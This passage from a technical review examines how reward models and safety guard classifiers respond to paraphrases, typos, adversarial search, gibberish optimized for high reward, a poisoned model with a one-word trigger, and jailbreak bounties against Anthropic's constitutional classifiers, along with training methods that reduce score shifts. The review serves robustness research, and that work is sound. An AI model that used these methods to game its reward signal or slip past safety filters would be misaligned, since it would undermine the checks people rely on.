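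Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, use a more sensitive measure. They take the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the better response, which they call the model's confidence, and compare it before and after an edit. For pair $i$, with confidence $c_i$ before the edit and $c'_i$ after it,

$$\Delta_i = c_i - c'_i, \qquad \hat{e} = \frac{\mathrm{mean}(\Delta)}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta)}.$$

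The effect size $\hat{e}$ is positive if the edit tends to lower the model's confidence in the better response. Zang and colleagues test whether a fall could be due to chance by randomly flipping the sign of each $\Delta_i$ and recomputing the test statistic many times. If the edit had no systematic effect, swapping the original and edited versions of a pair wouldn't matter, so the real data should look like the shuffled data. Because they test ten edits on each model, they also use a stricter significance threshold to limit false positives.

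They applied the method to 26 reward models, using pairs from the chat section of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. Five of the edits alter the prompt and five alter the responses. By the significance marks in their results, translating the responses lowered confidence in 22 of the models, and replacing key words with synonyms did so in 20. A meaningless username after the prompt had a significant effect on 12 models and typing errors in the prompt on 11, but extra spaces around punctuation affected only 3. In all, 22 models have a significant fall under at least one edit, and 15 have one under both an edit to the prompt and an edit to the responses. (Zang and colleagues put the last number at 21, which doesn't match their own table.)

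Several models appear in both reWordBench and *Reward Auditor*, and both studies tested the effect of a username. In reWordBench, a Twitter handle lowered the accuracy of GRM-Llama3-8B from 90% to 89% and that of InternLM2-20B from 89% to 88%. In *Reward Auditor*, the effect sizes of a username on the same two models were 0.23 and 0.27, both significant. The studies used different texts, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results are what we would expect if small edits often narrow the margin and seldom reverse it.

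The effect size measures how consistent a shift is, not how large it is. If confidence fell by between 0.001 and 0.003 on every pair, spread evenly over that range, the effect size would be above 3, although hardly any preference would be close to changing. If confidence fell by 0.3 on half the pairs and rose by 0.3 on the other half, the effect size would be zero. The test also detects only falls. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, formatting the responses in structured Markdown gave an effect size of −0.49, slightly larger in absolute terms than the 0.45 for synonyms. Only the synonym result counts against the model, but its score depends on irrelevant features in both cases, unless the structured version really is easier to compare.

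That doubt applies to several of the edits to responses. One of them expands a response into a more detailed version, and a reader might well change their mind about which of two responses is better after both are expanded. Synonym and spacing changes are cleaner tests because they are less likely to change which response a reader prefers.

A model that passes one of these audits may still fail another. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model that lost 17 points under typing errors in reWordBench had no significant fall in *Reward Auditor*, perhaps because Zang and colleagues put the typing errors only in the prompt. Some of its effects in *Reward Auditor* were as large as 0.19 without reaching significance, while an effect of 0.11 for Qwen3-8B was marked as significant. The lack of significant results is therefore weak evidence that the Skywork model is stable.

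Zang and colleagues then tested whether unstable reward models produce worse language models. They took five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train one language model on clean prompts and another on altered prompts and responses. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the language model from the altered setting to its clean counterpart less often when the reward model's risk score was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Picking reward models from the two ends of the scale made a strong correlation easier to get. If the preference rates separated the two groups completely but their order within each group were random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The experiment supports a difference between very stable and very unstable reward models, but provides much less evidence about those in between.

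### Scoring every possible one-token response

Trying every possible edit is easy when a response is a single token, but impossible for ordinary texts. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 replies for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

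GRM-Llama3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, gave its highest score, 3.36, to the reply "freedom" and its lowest, −11.43, to a fragment of programming code. Replacing one with the other is a single substitution, so the model's Lipschitz constant is at least 14.8. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a preference of more than 99.9999% for "freedom". A certificate that divides the margin by the constant would need a margin above 14.8 to cover one substitution, so the margin of 2.0 in the earlier example would be too small.

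Most of this range is appropriate, because a fragment of code is a terrible answer to the question and a reward model should score it far below "freedom". A one-token response is also an extreme case, because the edit replaces the whole response. The same substitution in a long answer may change the score much less, but a single constant for all texts has to be large enough for the shortest ones. Any useful bound for longer responses would have to depend on the text.

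Score differences between tokens with the same meaning are more worrying. The 3-billion-parameter model scored "LOVE" at 3.25, "Love" at 2.67 and "love" at 2.28. The gap between "LOVE" and "love" corresponds to a 72% preference for the version in capitals. GRM-Gemma2-2B, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, scored the three versions within 0.3 of each other, and adding a space before "love" changed the score by only 0.03.

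Comparisons between models need care because their scales differ widely. Across the tokens shared by all the models, score variance was 12.0 for one Skywork model and below 0.001 for ArmoRM. The 3-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 1.6. Capital letters therefore moved its score by 0.6 standard deviations, and its full range was about nine standard deviations.

Christian and colleagues also found that more common words tended to score higher. This held for eight of the ten models on the "greatest thing" question, and for five once they controlled for how positive each word is. Replacing a rare word with a common synonym may therefore raise the reward slightly without improving the answer. Words for some groups of people scored very low. The 3-billion-parameter model gave "homosexuals" −11.31, close to its score for the worst fragment of code. Christian and colleagues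 suspect that such words are overrepresented in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data. If the effect carries over to longer responses, a good answer could score lower because it names one of these groups.

A check that the meaning stays the same does not apply to this experiment, because nearly all the tokens differ in meaning and the researchers wanted to know how the models score them.

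### Rewording and errors in mathematical solutions

The steadiest scores come from process reward models, which rate each step of a solution and not just the finished response. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models with 7 billion parameters each, one from Skywork and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. The Skywork model estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest score for any step. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

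Four edits keep the reasoning intact and four damage it. The table gives the average change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
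| False assumption added | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Rewording barely changed either score, with a difference below 0.1 for the great majority of solutions. Since a rephrased step may share few tokens with the original, this is strong evidence of stability on average. But some of that stability arises because the scores are also insensitive to changes in the reasoning. The lower half of the table shows that Skywork's score fell by only 0.15 on average when the researchers inserted a false assumption, and Qwen's hardly changed when they removed the question entirely.

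Tiwari and colleagues write that Skywork's model reliably gives a lower score when the question is unrelated and that Qwen's model mostly does not, but their averages show that Qwen's score falls more. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the results for unrelated questions are best left out of comparisons between the models.

GPT-4o generated the edits and also checked that the reworded solutions had the same operations, results and logic. People reviewed only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5, and removed those with faulty edits. This was a sensible use of limited reviewing time, but it meant that a faulty paraphrase could be removed at this stage only if it had moved the score a lot. The averages probably changed little, but the largest shifts, which determine a worst-case bound, may look rarer than they are.

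Scores are also less stable on text from a model that was trained to maximize them. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model using scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model as the reward, then rephrased its solutions to new problems. Much of the reward evidently depended on the wording, because rephrasing lowered the average from 0.641 to 0.472. This drop was many times larger than the one rephrasing caused in ordinary solutions, although the figures for ordinary solutions come from the larger Skywork model.

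### Paraphrases and guard models

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured the label flip rate of safety classifiers, which is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changes the classifier's decision. The paper tested six guard models from three families: Meta's LLaMA Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each model's score is the probability that a response is safe, and the model flags the response if the score is below 0.5.

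The first three columns of figures group the original responses by score. The fourth covers all responses that the model flagged, and the last covers the confidently safe responses again, rewritten in an unusual style. All figures are percentages.

| Guard model (parameters) | Score 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.75 | 0.75–1 | All below 0.5 | 0.75–1, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard (1 billion) | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 79.5 | 13.3 |
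| LLaMA Guard (8 billion) | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 59.1 | 6.5 |
| Granite Guardian (2 billion) | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 67.4 | 49.4 |
| Granite Guardian (8 billion) | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 79.7 | 18.9 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 63.6 | 11.5 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 59.4 | 9.7 |

Most flagged responses had at least one ordinary paraphrase that was not flagged, while paraphrasing almost never caused a confidently safe response to be flagged. This would be a serious weakness in a safety filter if the figures held up, because it matters most that harmful texts stay flagged.

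There are good reasons to doubt the precision of these flip rates. Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many responses each group contains, but some rates match small counts. A rate of 83.33% could be five flips among six responses, 76.92% could be ten among thirteen, and 53.12% could be seventeen among thirty-two, though the true counts may be multiples of these. If the ambiguous group for the larger LLaMA Guard had only six responses, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to nearly 100%. Some groups must be bigger, since the larger Granite Guardian's rate of 23.55% requires at least 242 responses, and its rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500.

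These numbers also show that the groups differ greatly in size. Pinneri and Louizos weight the three groups equally, which gives an average flip rate of 36% across the six models. A typical response in their data would flip far less often, because so many responses are confidently safe.

Rescaling a model's probabilities can also move responses between groups without changing any decisions. When Pinneri and Louizos did this to the larger ShieldGemma, the flip rate in its ambiguous group fell from 50% to 3%. The column for all flagged responses is unaffected, since the rescaling leaves every response on the same side of 0.5, so it is better for comparing models. Its values still range from 59% to 80%.

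It is less clear whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. One small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote the original responses, paraphrased them and judged which paraphrases were equivalent. Pinneri and Louizos tested it as a judge on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They cite a precision above 90% for very similar pairs, but at the similarity cut-off they say they used, 64% of the pairs it accepted were truly similar. Precision rose above 90% only when they accepted just its most confident verdicts, which missed 93% of the similar pairs. Precision may be higher on real paraphrases, because only a quarter of the test pairs were similar.

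Even a few bad paraphrases matter, because one is enough to count as a flip. If 5% of the accepted paraphrases had changed the meaning, 40% of sets of ten would contain at least one. In one example from the paper, the larger LLaMA Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. The second sentence lets authorized people in and sounds like security advice, so a different score seems reasonable. Some of the flagged responses may also have been harmless, in which case a flip would correct a mistake.

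Two refusals are better evidence of real instability. One guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, which is low enough to flag it. People wrote and checked these paraphrases. The sentences aren't quite synonymous, since the second implies that the conversation is unsafe, but both are harmless refusals.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the larger LLaMA Guard on a set of hand-written refusals to many different prompts. Most refusals had an average score above 0.97, so the model nearly always classified them as safe. But a high average can hide large differences on individual prompts. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976, yet its score differed from that of a standard refusal by 0.99 on at least one prompt.

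Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. Between 6% and 49% of the confidently safe responses then had at least one version that the guard model flagged, compared with fewer than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. The stylized rewrites are more likely to distort the meaning, and few users write in these styles. But the low flip rates for safe responses evidently depend on paraphrases that stay close to ordinary prose.

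## How scores change when the edits are chosen to do damage

The paraphrases, typing errors and formatting changes described so far weren't chosen to fool any particular scorer. Someone trying to get past a filter can look for edits that do, by trying one, checking the result and keeping it if it helps. Researchers automate this search, and AI companies pay people to do it by hand. These efforts succeed far more often than ordinary edits, but they usually change many more than a few tokens, so their success rates mean little without the number of edits.

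### What a search can prove

Let $K(x)$ be the smallest number of edits that changes a scorer's decision on a text $x$, and let $K_s(x)$ be the number that a particular search used. If a certificate covers $R(x)$ edits, then

$$R(x) + 1 \leq K(x) \leq K_s(x).$$

If the certificate covers three edits and the search succeeds after 40, the smallest number of edits that can succeed is between 4 and 40. A better search might succeed after 12, lowering the upper limit. The share of texts that survive a search is also only an upper limit on the share that are robust, so better searches may lower it too.

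A successful search also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If $K_s$ edits to one response close a gap of $m$, at least one of them moved the score by $m/K_s$ or more, so $L \geq m/K_s$. Suppose response A leads response B by 2.0 and a search closes the gap with 40 edits to B. This shows only that $L$ is at least 0.05. If $L$ were exactly 0.05, a certificate could guarantee that A stays ahead after up to 39 edits to B. A scorer can therefore still be smooth enough for a useful guarantee against a small number of edits, even when a search that makes many edits succeeds.

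### How many edits it takes for a worse response to win

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, counted how many steps a search took to make a rejected response score higher than the chosen one. They used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one chosen response and three rejected ones, giving 300 searches for each kind of edit. One search made simple changes to characters and words. Another swapped tokens using HotFlip, which needs access to the model's weights. A third replaced words with alternatives that were plausible in context according to a language model.

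The table shows how often each search succeeded, with the average number of steps in brackets. Tamber and colleagues trained the first reward model themselves and did not train it to resist such edits. The others are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and, as far as the researchers know, were not trained to resist them either.

| Edits | Tamber and colleagues' model, 3 billion parameters | Skywork, 1 billion | Skywork, 3 billion | Skywork, 8 billion |
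|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word changes | 93.3% (98) | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| HotFlip token swaps | 95.3% (94) | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Plausible word swaps | 99.3% (49) | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |

Each search was limited to 512 steps, and the averages appear to count each failure as 512. Successful searches on the first model took about 68, 73 and 45 steps on average. The search that used plausible word swaps was the most successful on every model, even though it needs only the model's scores. Keeping a reward model's weights secret therefore offers little protection if someone can query it freely.

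The Skywork model with 3 billion parameters was much more robust to these edits than Tamber and colleagues' model, although both started from the same Llama model. Skywork's developers trained on 26 million preference pairs, far more than Tamber and colleagues used, which may explain the difference. Size doesn't explain it, because the Skywork model with 8 billion parameters did about as badly as the one with 1 billion.

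Even 45 steps, at one word swap each, could replace almost a quarter of a 200-word response, and the result may no longer deserve the original's low score. In one published example, word swaps added garbled remarks about illegality to the end of a harmful answer. A reader might give some credit for those remarks, although most of the harmful instructions remained. Simple character changes to the same answer produced mostly nonsense, which deserves no credit.

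The averages also can't be used to tell how many responses needed only a handful of edits, which matters most for a guarantee over small edits. Tamber and colleagues left out every prompt on which any of the tested models already preferred a rejected response. A fair comparison required this, but it probably removed many pairs with narrow margins, where a few edits would have been enough.

Edits made without a search had much less effect. When Tamber and colleagues inserted an unrelated sentence into a chosen response, their model's score rose in 2.3% of cases. Any increase counted as a success in that test, whereas a search succeeded only if it closed the whole score gap between two responses.

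A weak search can make a model look robust. Tamber and colleagues tested this on retrievers, which score how relevant a passage is to a query, using simple character and word changes:

| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 99.7% |
| Training against these edits | 9% | 78% |

With the smaller search, the second retriever seems to resist nine attempts out of ten. The larger search found edits that worked in more than three quarters of cases, and an even larger one might find more. This comparison was not repeated on reward models, but any failure rate from a limited search can understate how often damaging edits exist.

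### Rewrites, added phrases and planted triggers

A search over edits meant to preserve meaning can often reverse which of two responses a reward model prefers. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measured this on four models, using response pairs from harmlessness data published by Anthropic and from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly.

For the rewrites, GPT-4o repeatedly reworded both responses until the preference flipped or the search reached its limit. For the added phrases, the researchers appended a warning to the better response and an endorsement to the worse one. They tried up to five such pairs of phrases and counted a reversal if any pair flipped the preference. In the table, "correct before" is the percentage of response pairs that the model ranked correctly before the edits. The other columns show the percentage of those response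 pairs that each kind of edit reversed.

| Reward model (parameters) | Harmlessness: correct before | Rewrites | Phrases | TruthfulQA: correct before | Rewrites | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama (8 billion) | 61.9 | 41.0 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 63.1 | 85.0 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen (4 billion) | 63.8 | 37.8 | 33.1 | 28.4 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Beaver (7 billion) | 53.0 | 53.2 | 76.0 | 14.4 | 60.0 | 99.4 |
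| Poisoned model (7 billion) | 73.9 | 30.7 | 26.6 | 63.6 | 27.7 | 23.9 |

The harmlessness figures are more informative than the TruthfulQA figures. Three of the models did much worse than chance on TruthfulQA before any edits, so few correctly ranked pairs were left for the edits to reverse (155 for Beaver), and the models may have ranked many of those correctly by only a small margin. Some labels may also be wrong, because an automatic similarity score decided which generated answers counted as worse.

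The added phrases work much like the misleading code comments in reWordBench. They don't change the answer itself, but they are whole sentences containing false claims about its quality. Beaver was the most vulnerable to them, although its developers had trained it for safety.

The rewrites come closer to a test of stability under rewording, if GPT-4o followed its instruction to keep the meaning. As with the paraphrases of guard-model responses, a single rewrite that changes the meaning can be enough to flip the order, and a search that keeps rewriting until the order flips has many chances to produce one. Some reversals may be justified, so the rate of unjustified ones is probably somewhat lower than the table suggests.

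A planted trigger is the clearest case of a tiny edit with a large effect. The makers of the fourth model deliberately poisoned 10% of its training examples so that a particular word in the prompt would reverse its preferences. Inserting that word reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences on the harmlessness pairs and 96.9% on TruthfulQA. The pairs whose preferences reversed could not be certified as robust to a single inserted word.

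Without the trigger, this model looks like the best of the four. It ranked the most pairs correctly on both datasets and had the lowest reversal rates under rewrites and phrases. Random testing would be very unlikely to find the trigger, since a random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching a one-token trigger. These results are no evidence that ordinary reward models contain such triggers, but good results on other edits can't rule one out.

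### What changes inside the model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes these reversals to a small number of "unstable features" inside the model. To look for them, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a set of 16,384. They then trained a small classifier to distinguish reversed pairs from original ones, using the differences between the features of the two responses in each pair.

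On the harmlessness pairs, a classifier given the raw internal vectors recognized rewrites with 51% to 56% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. With the sparse features, accuracy reached 92% to 95%. For the planted trigger, switching to sparse features raised accuracy from 54% to 93%. Most sparse features barely changed between original and edited pairs, but a small group changed a lot, including many that were rarely active on ordinary text.

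This shows that the edits mainly affect a small set of features, but not that those features cause the reversals. Suppressing features is a better test of cause. With 200 of the 16,384 features suppressed, the poisoned model returned to the correct preference in 95% of the harmlessness pairs that the trigger had reversed. For rewrites, the same approach corrected only 26% to 44% of the reversed pairs, depending on the model. The trigger seems to act through a few features, while the effect of rewording is spread across more of them.

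The classifier compared pairs reworded by GPT-4o with original ones, so it may have succeeded partly by recognizing GPT-4o's writing style, even if that style had nothing to do with the reversal. When Claude wrote the paraphrases instead, detection accuracy on the Llama-based Skywork model fell from 95% to 73%. That is still well above chance, so style isn't the whole explanation, but the 95% figure overstates how well the features identify unstable preferences in general.

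### Gibberish that outscores good answers

A search that is free to change the whole text can push scores far beyond those of any normal answer. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to look for text that no reader would take for an answer but that a reward model scores highly. The researchers' main target was the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from the previous tables, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They ran two versions of the search, on this model and on a related one based on Qwen, and compared the results with GPT-5's answers and with random tokens.

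The table gives average scores on 100 prompts. The percentages in brackets show how often a text scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Skywork-V2, Llama (8 billion) | Skywork-V2, Qwen (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from one search | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Gibberish from the other search | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
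| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |

On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap of 26.3 between the model's scores of +43.78 and +17.48 implies a probability of about four in a trillion that GPT-5's answer is the preferred one. All 800 texts from that search scored higher than the corresponding GPT-5 answer, so the gap doesn't come from a few outliers.

The Llama-based model gives nearly all gibberish low scores, but rare exceptions score 47 points higher. Random sampling would practically never find them, so someone who tested the model only with random tokens would conclude that it reliably scores gibberish low. The search started with bad texts, which averaged −18.15 before any training. The two searches ended ten points apart on this model, so relying on the weaker one would have understated the problem, and the highest possible score may be higher than either search found.

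The experiment is much weaker evidence about small edits. Both the random and the optimized texts are at most about 2,048 tokens long, so at most about 2,048 edits are needed to turn one into the other. Spread evenly over that many edits, the score difference of 47.2 is only 0.023 per edit. A reward model with a Lipschitz constant of 0.023 would be extremely smooth compared with the earlier examples, yet it could still give these scores. Smoothness limits how much the score can change per edit, but it doesn't guarantee that texts far from any good answer score low.

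Some evidence suggests that scores change more steeply near the end of the texts. Zhang and colleagues truncated the texts from one search at 256-token intervals and scored them with the Llama-based model. The average score was about +7 after 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, and rose above +30 with the last 256 tokens. That is about 0.09 per added token, but they didn't score any points in between, so a few tokens may account for most of the rise.

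These results show a worst case that ordinary training may not reach. RLHF also trains a language model toward high rewards, but developers usually penalize the model for drifting far from its original way of writing, and Zhang and colleagues turned that penalty off.

### Red-teaming results for deployed classifiers

For safety classifiers, the best public evidence about deliberate attacks comes from red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so its developers can measure and fix its weaknesses. Automatic searches with full access to a system usually succeed. Chen and colleagues found that such a search reduced most of the deterministic defences they tested (those without random steps) to nearly 0% robustness. But users of a commercial system can't see its weights or internal scores, so red-teaming under normal access is closer to a real attack.

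Red-teamers can write whatever they like, so their results can't be converted into a number of edits. They also attack whole systems, where an attack has to get past the classifiers and get the language model to answer in useful detail. The results therefore measure the effort needed to get through the whole system, not how smooth any one classifier is.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype Anthropic had built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It used one classifier to read prompts and another to read responses. The researchers invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. They estimated that participants spent about 4,700 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

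No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and none answered more than six with a similar level of detail. One report seemed to succeed, but an implementation error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the response. A guarantee for the classifier alone would not have covered that error.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests for normal use. A later version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the project, reports that 10,000 automatically written jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The prompts included attacks meant to get around classifiers, but they were fixed in advance, whereas a person would adapt to the system's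 answers.

Anthropic then opened a guarded system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

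The conditions helped the participants in some ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, though in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the system.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four systems, ending with the successor that Anthropic built for production. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. In this comparison, a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight at that standard.

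| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and responses | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0 |

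The production system also runs a low-compute screen on everything and sends suspicious cases to a better classifier, but its screen takes the guarded model's internal vectors as input. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and its classifiers needed 3.5% as much compute as the pair in the first row.

The improvement over the oldest system is probably real, but one vulnerability is weak evidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each query had the same independent chance of success, there would be one or none about 12% of the time. There is even less evidence that the production system is more robust than the two systems in the middle rows. The tests also differed in which language model the classifiers guarded, and partly in the questions and payments.

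The zero for the third system is also misleading on its own. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

Getting past the classifiers can also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two of the methods that had worked against the oldest system and applied them to a benchmark of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other. Lower accuracy makes an attack less useful, but the difference between the two methods suggests that a better search could find ones that reduce accuracy less.

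## Training scorers to give similar scores to similar texts

The Bradley-Terry loss falls as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses grows, but it has no term that limits how much a score changes when only the wording changes. Most attempts to make scorers smoother add such a term. Developers alter each training text and penalize the scorer if its score changes, or only if it rises. The benefit depends heavily on which alterations they use in training and which they use in testing.

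### Penalizing score differences between paraphrases

Wu and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a dataset of conversations in which every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ comes with quality ratings, summarized here as one score $s$. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each response, and training minimized the average of

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

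The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes any difference between the response's score and its paraphrase's. For the main results, $\alpha$ was 10. Wu and colleagues compared this "regularized" model with a standard one, trained on the first term alone, and an "augmented" one, which treated the paraphrases as extra examples with the same ratings:

$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \big(r(x,\tilde{y}) - s\big)^2.$$

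The augmented loss also favours similar scores, but more weakly than the regularized loss. If $m$ is the average of the two scores and $g$ is the gap between them, the augmented loss equals $2(m-s)^2 + g^2/2$. The squared gap therefore has a quarter of the weight of the squared error, compared with ten times its weight in the regularized loss.

The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly before and after reWordBench's edits, with the drop in percentage points in brackets.

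| Subset | Standard | Augmented | Regularized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 (15.3) | 93.0 → 80.8 (12.2) | 90.5 → 82.6 (7.9) |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 (16.6) | 67.5 → 54.6 (12.9) | 66.4 → 57.7 (8.7) |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 (9.2) | 79.8 → 72.6 (7.2) | 78.9 → 73.1 (5.8) |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 (20.7) | 85.2 → 67.0 (18.2) | 84.9 → 69.1 (15.8) |

On Chat, regularization roughly halved the drop in accuracy from original to altered texts. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on the altered texts, but it also fell by 3.1 points on the originals, which made the drop smaller still. On Safety, the regularized model was less accurate than the standard one on both original and altered texts, so its smaller drop is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. However, it has no explicit examples of code or arithmetic either, and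 accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs still rose by 3.2 points.

More surprisingly, the training carried over well to other edits. On Chat, the average drop under edits other than paraphrase fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On Reasoning, it fell from 21.9 to 16.6, although the drop under paraphrase rose slightly, from 4.9 to 5.5. Learning to match paraphrases evidently made the model rely less on surface features in general.

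Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, either as the final answer or as training data for a language model. In the most favourable setting, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the regularized model's result in 59% of cases. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, so a judge from another model family would have been more independent.

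### Smoothness without accuracy

A scorer that gives every text the same number is useless, but its paraphrase penalty is zero. Only the accuracy term keeps training from producing such a scorer.

Training can also go part of the way there. Suppose a reward model's scores match the ratings exactly, the ratings have a variance of 1, and paraphrasing changes a score with a mean squared gap of 0.1. If training could do nothing except shrink all scores toward their average by a factor $k$, the loss with $\alpha = 10$ would be

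$$(1-k)^2 + 10 \times 0.1 \times k^2,$$

which is smallest at $k = 1/2$. Every gap between paraphrases would halve, so the model would look smoother. But every margin would halve too, and no ranking or certified radius would change. A smaller average change in score is therefore meaningful only relative to the margins. Shrinkage of this kind can't explain Wu and colleagues' results, because it leaves rankings alone.

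Training a guard model to give similar texts similar scores can cause serious errors if its threshold is fixed, because the training may move harmful texts across the threshold along with harmless ones.

### Choosing which score paraphrases should share

Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned the six guard models from their paraphrase tests without using any safety labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases, they computed a target $\hat{p}$ from the guard model's own scores $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then minimized the average distance from it:

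$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat{p}|.$$

This loss has no accuracy term, so the choice of target determines what the model learns. Suppose the model estimates the probability that each of five paraphrases is safe as 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags the first three. The mean of all five is 0.51, so training toward the mean would teach the model to let them all through.

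In the experiments, using each set's mean score as the training target pushed scores toward "safe", and some guard models ended up with no responses in the confidently unsafe group. The same happened with the median in the larger models. A few extreme scores can't explain the median result, since they hardly affect a median. Perhaps most sets had high scores to begin with, so the models were trained mainly on high targets.

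Pinneri and Louizos's alternative takes the shape of the distribution into account. It converts the scores to logits, finds their quartiles $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, and computes a measure of skewness:

$$\frac{Q_1 + Q_3 - 2Q_2}{Q_3 - Q_1}.$$

The target is the 25th percentile of the paraphrases' scores if a few are much higher than the rest, the 75th if a few are much lower, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric. In the example, the skewness is 0.45 and the target is 0.20, so training pulls the two high scores down.

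This "conservative" rule is not always cautious. When most paraphrases look safe and a few look harmful, it raises the low scores of those few. If one of those makes the harm easier to recognize, the model learns to miss the harm.

Choosing a target by flip rate alone would have favored the less accurate one. In the smaller models, training toward the mean left a flip rate of 3% among ambiguous responses, compared with 32% for the skew-aware target. But the mean target lowered accuracy on BeaverTails, a test set with human safety labels, by 1.3% in relative terms, while the skew-aware target raised it by 2.4%.

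The table gives the results of skew-aware training, in percent. The flip rate is the average over the three score groups, and accuracy is measured on BeaverTails.

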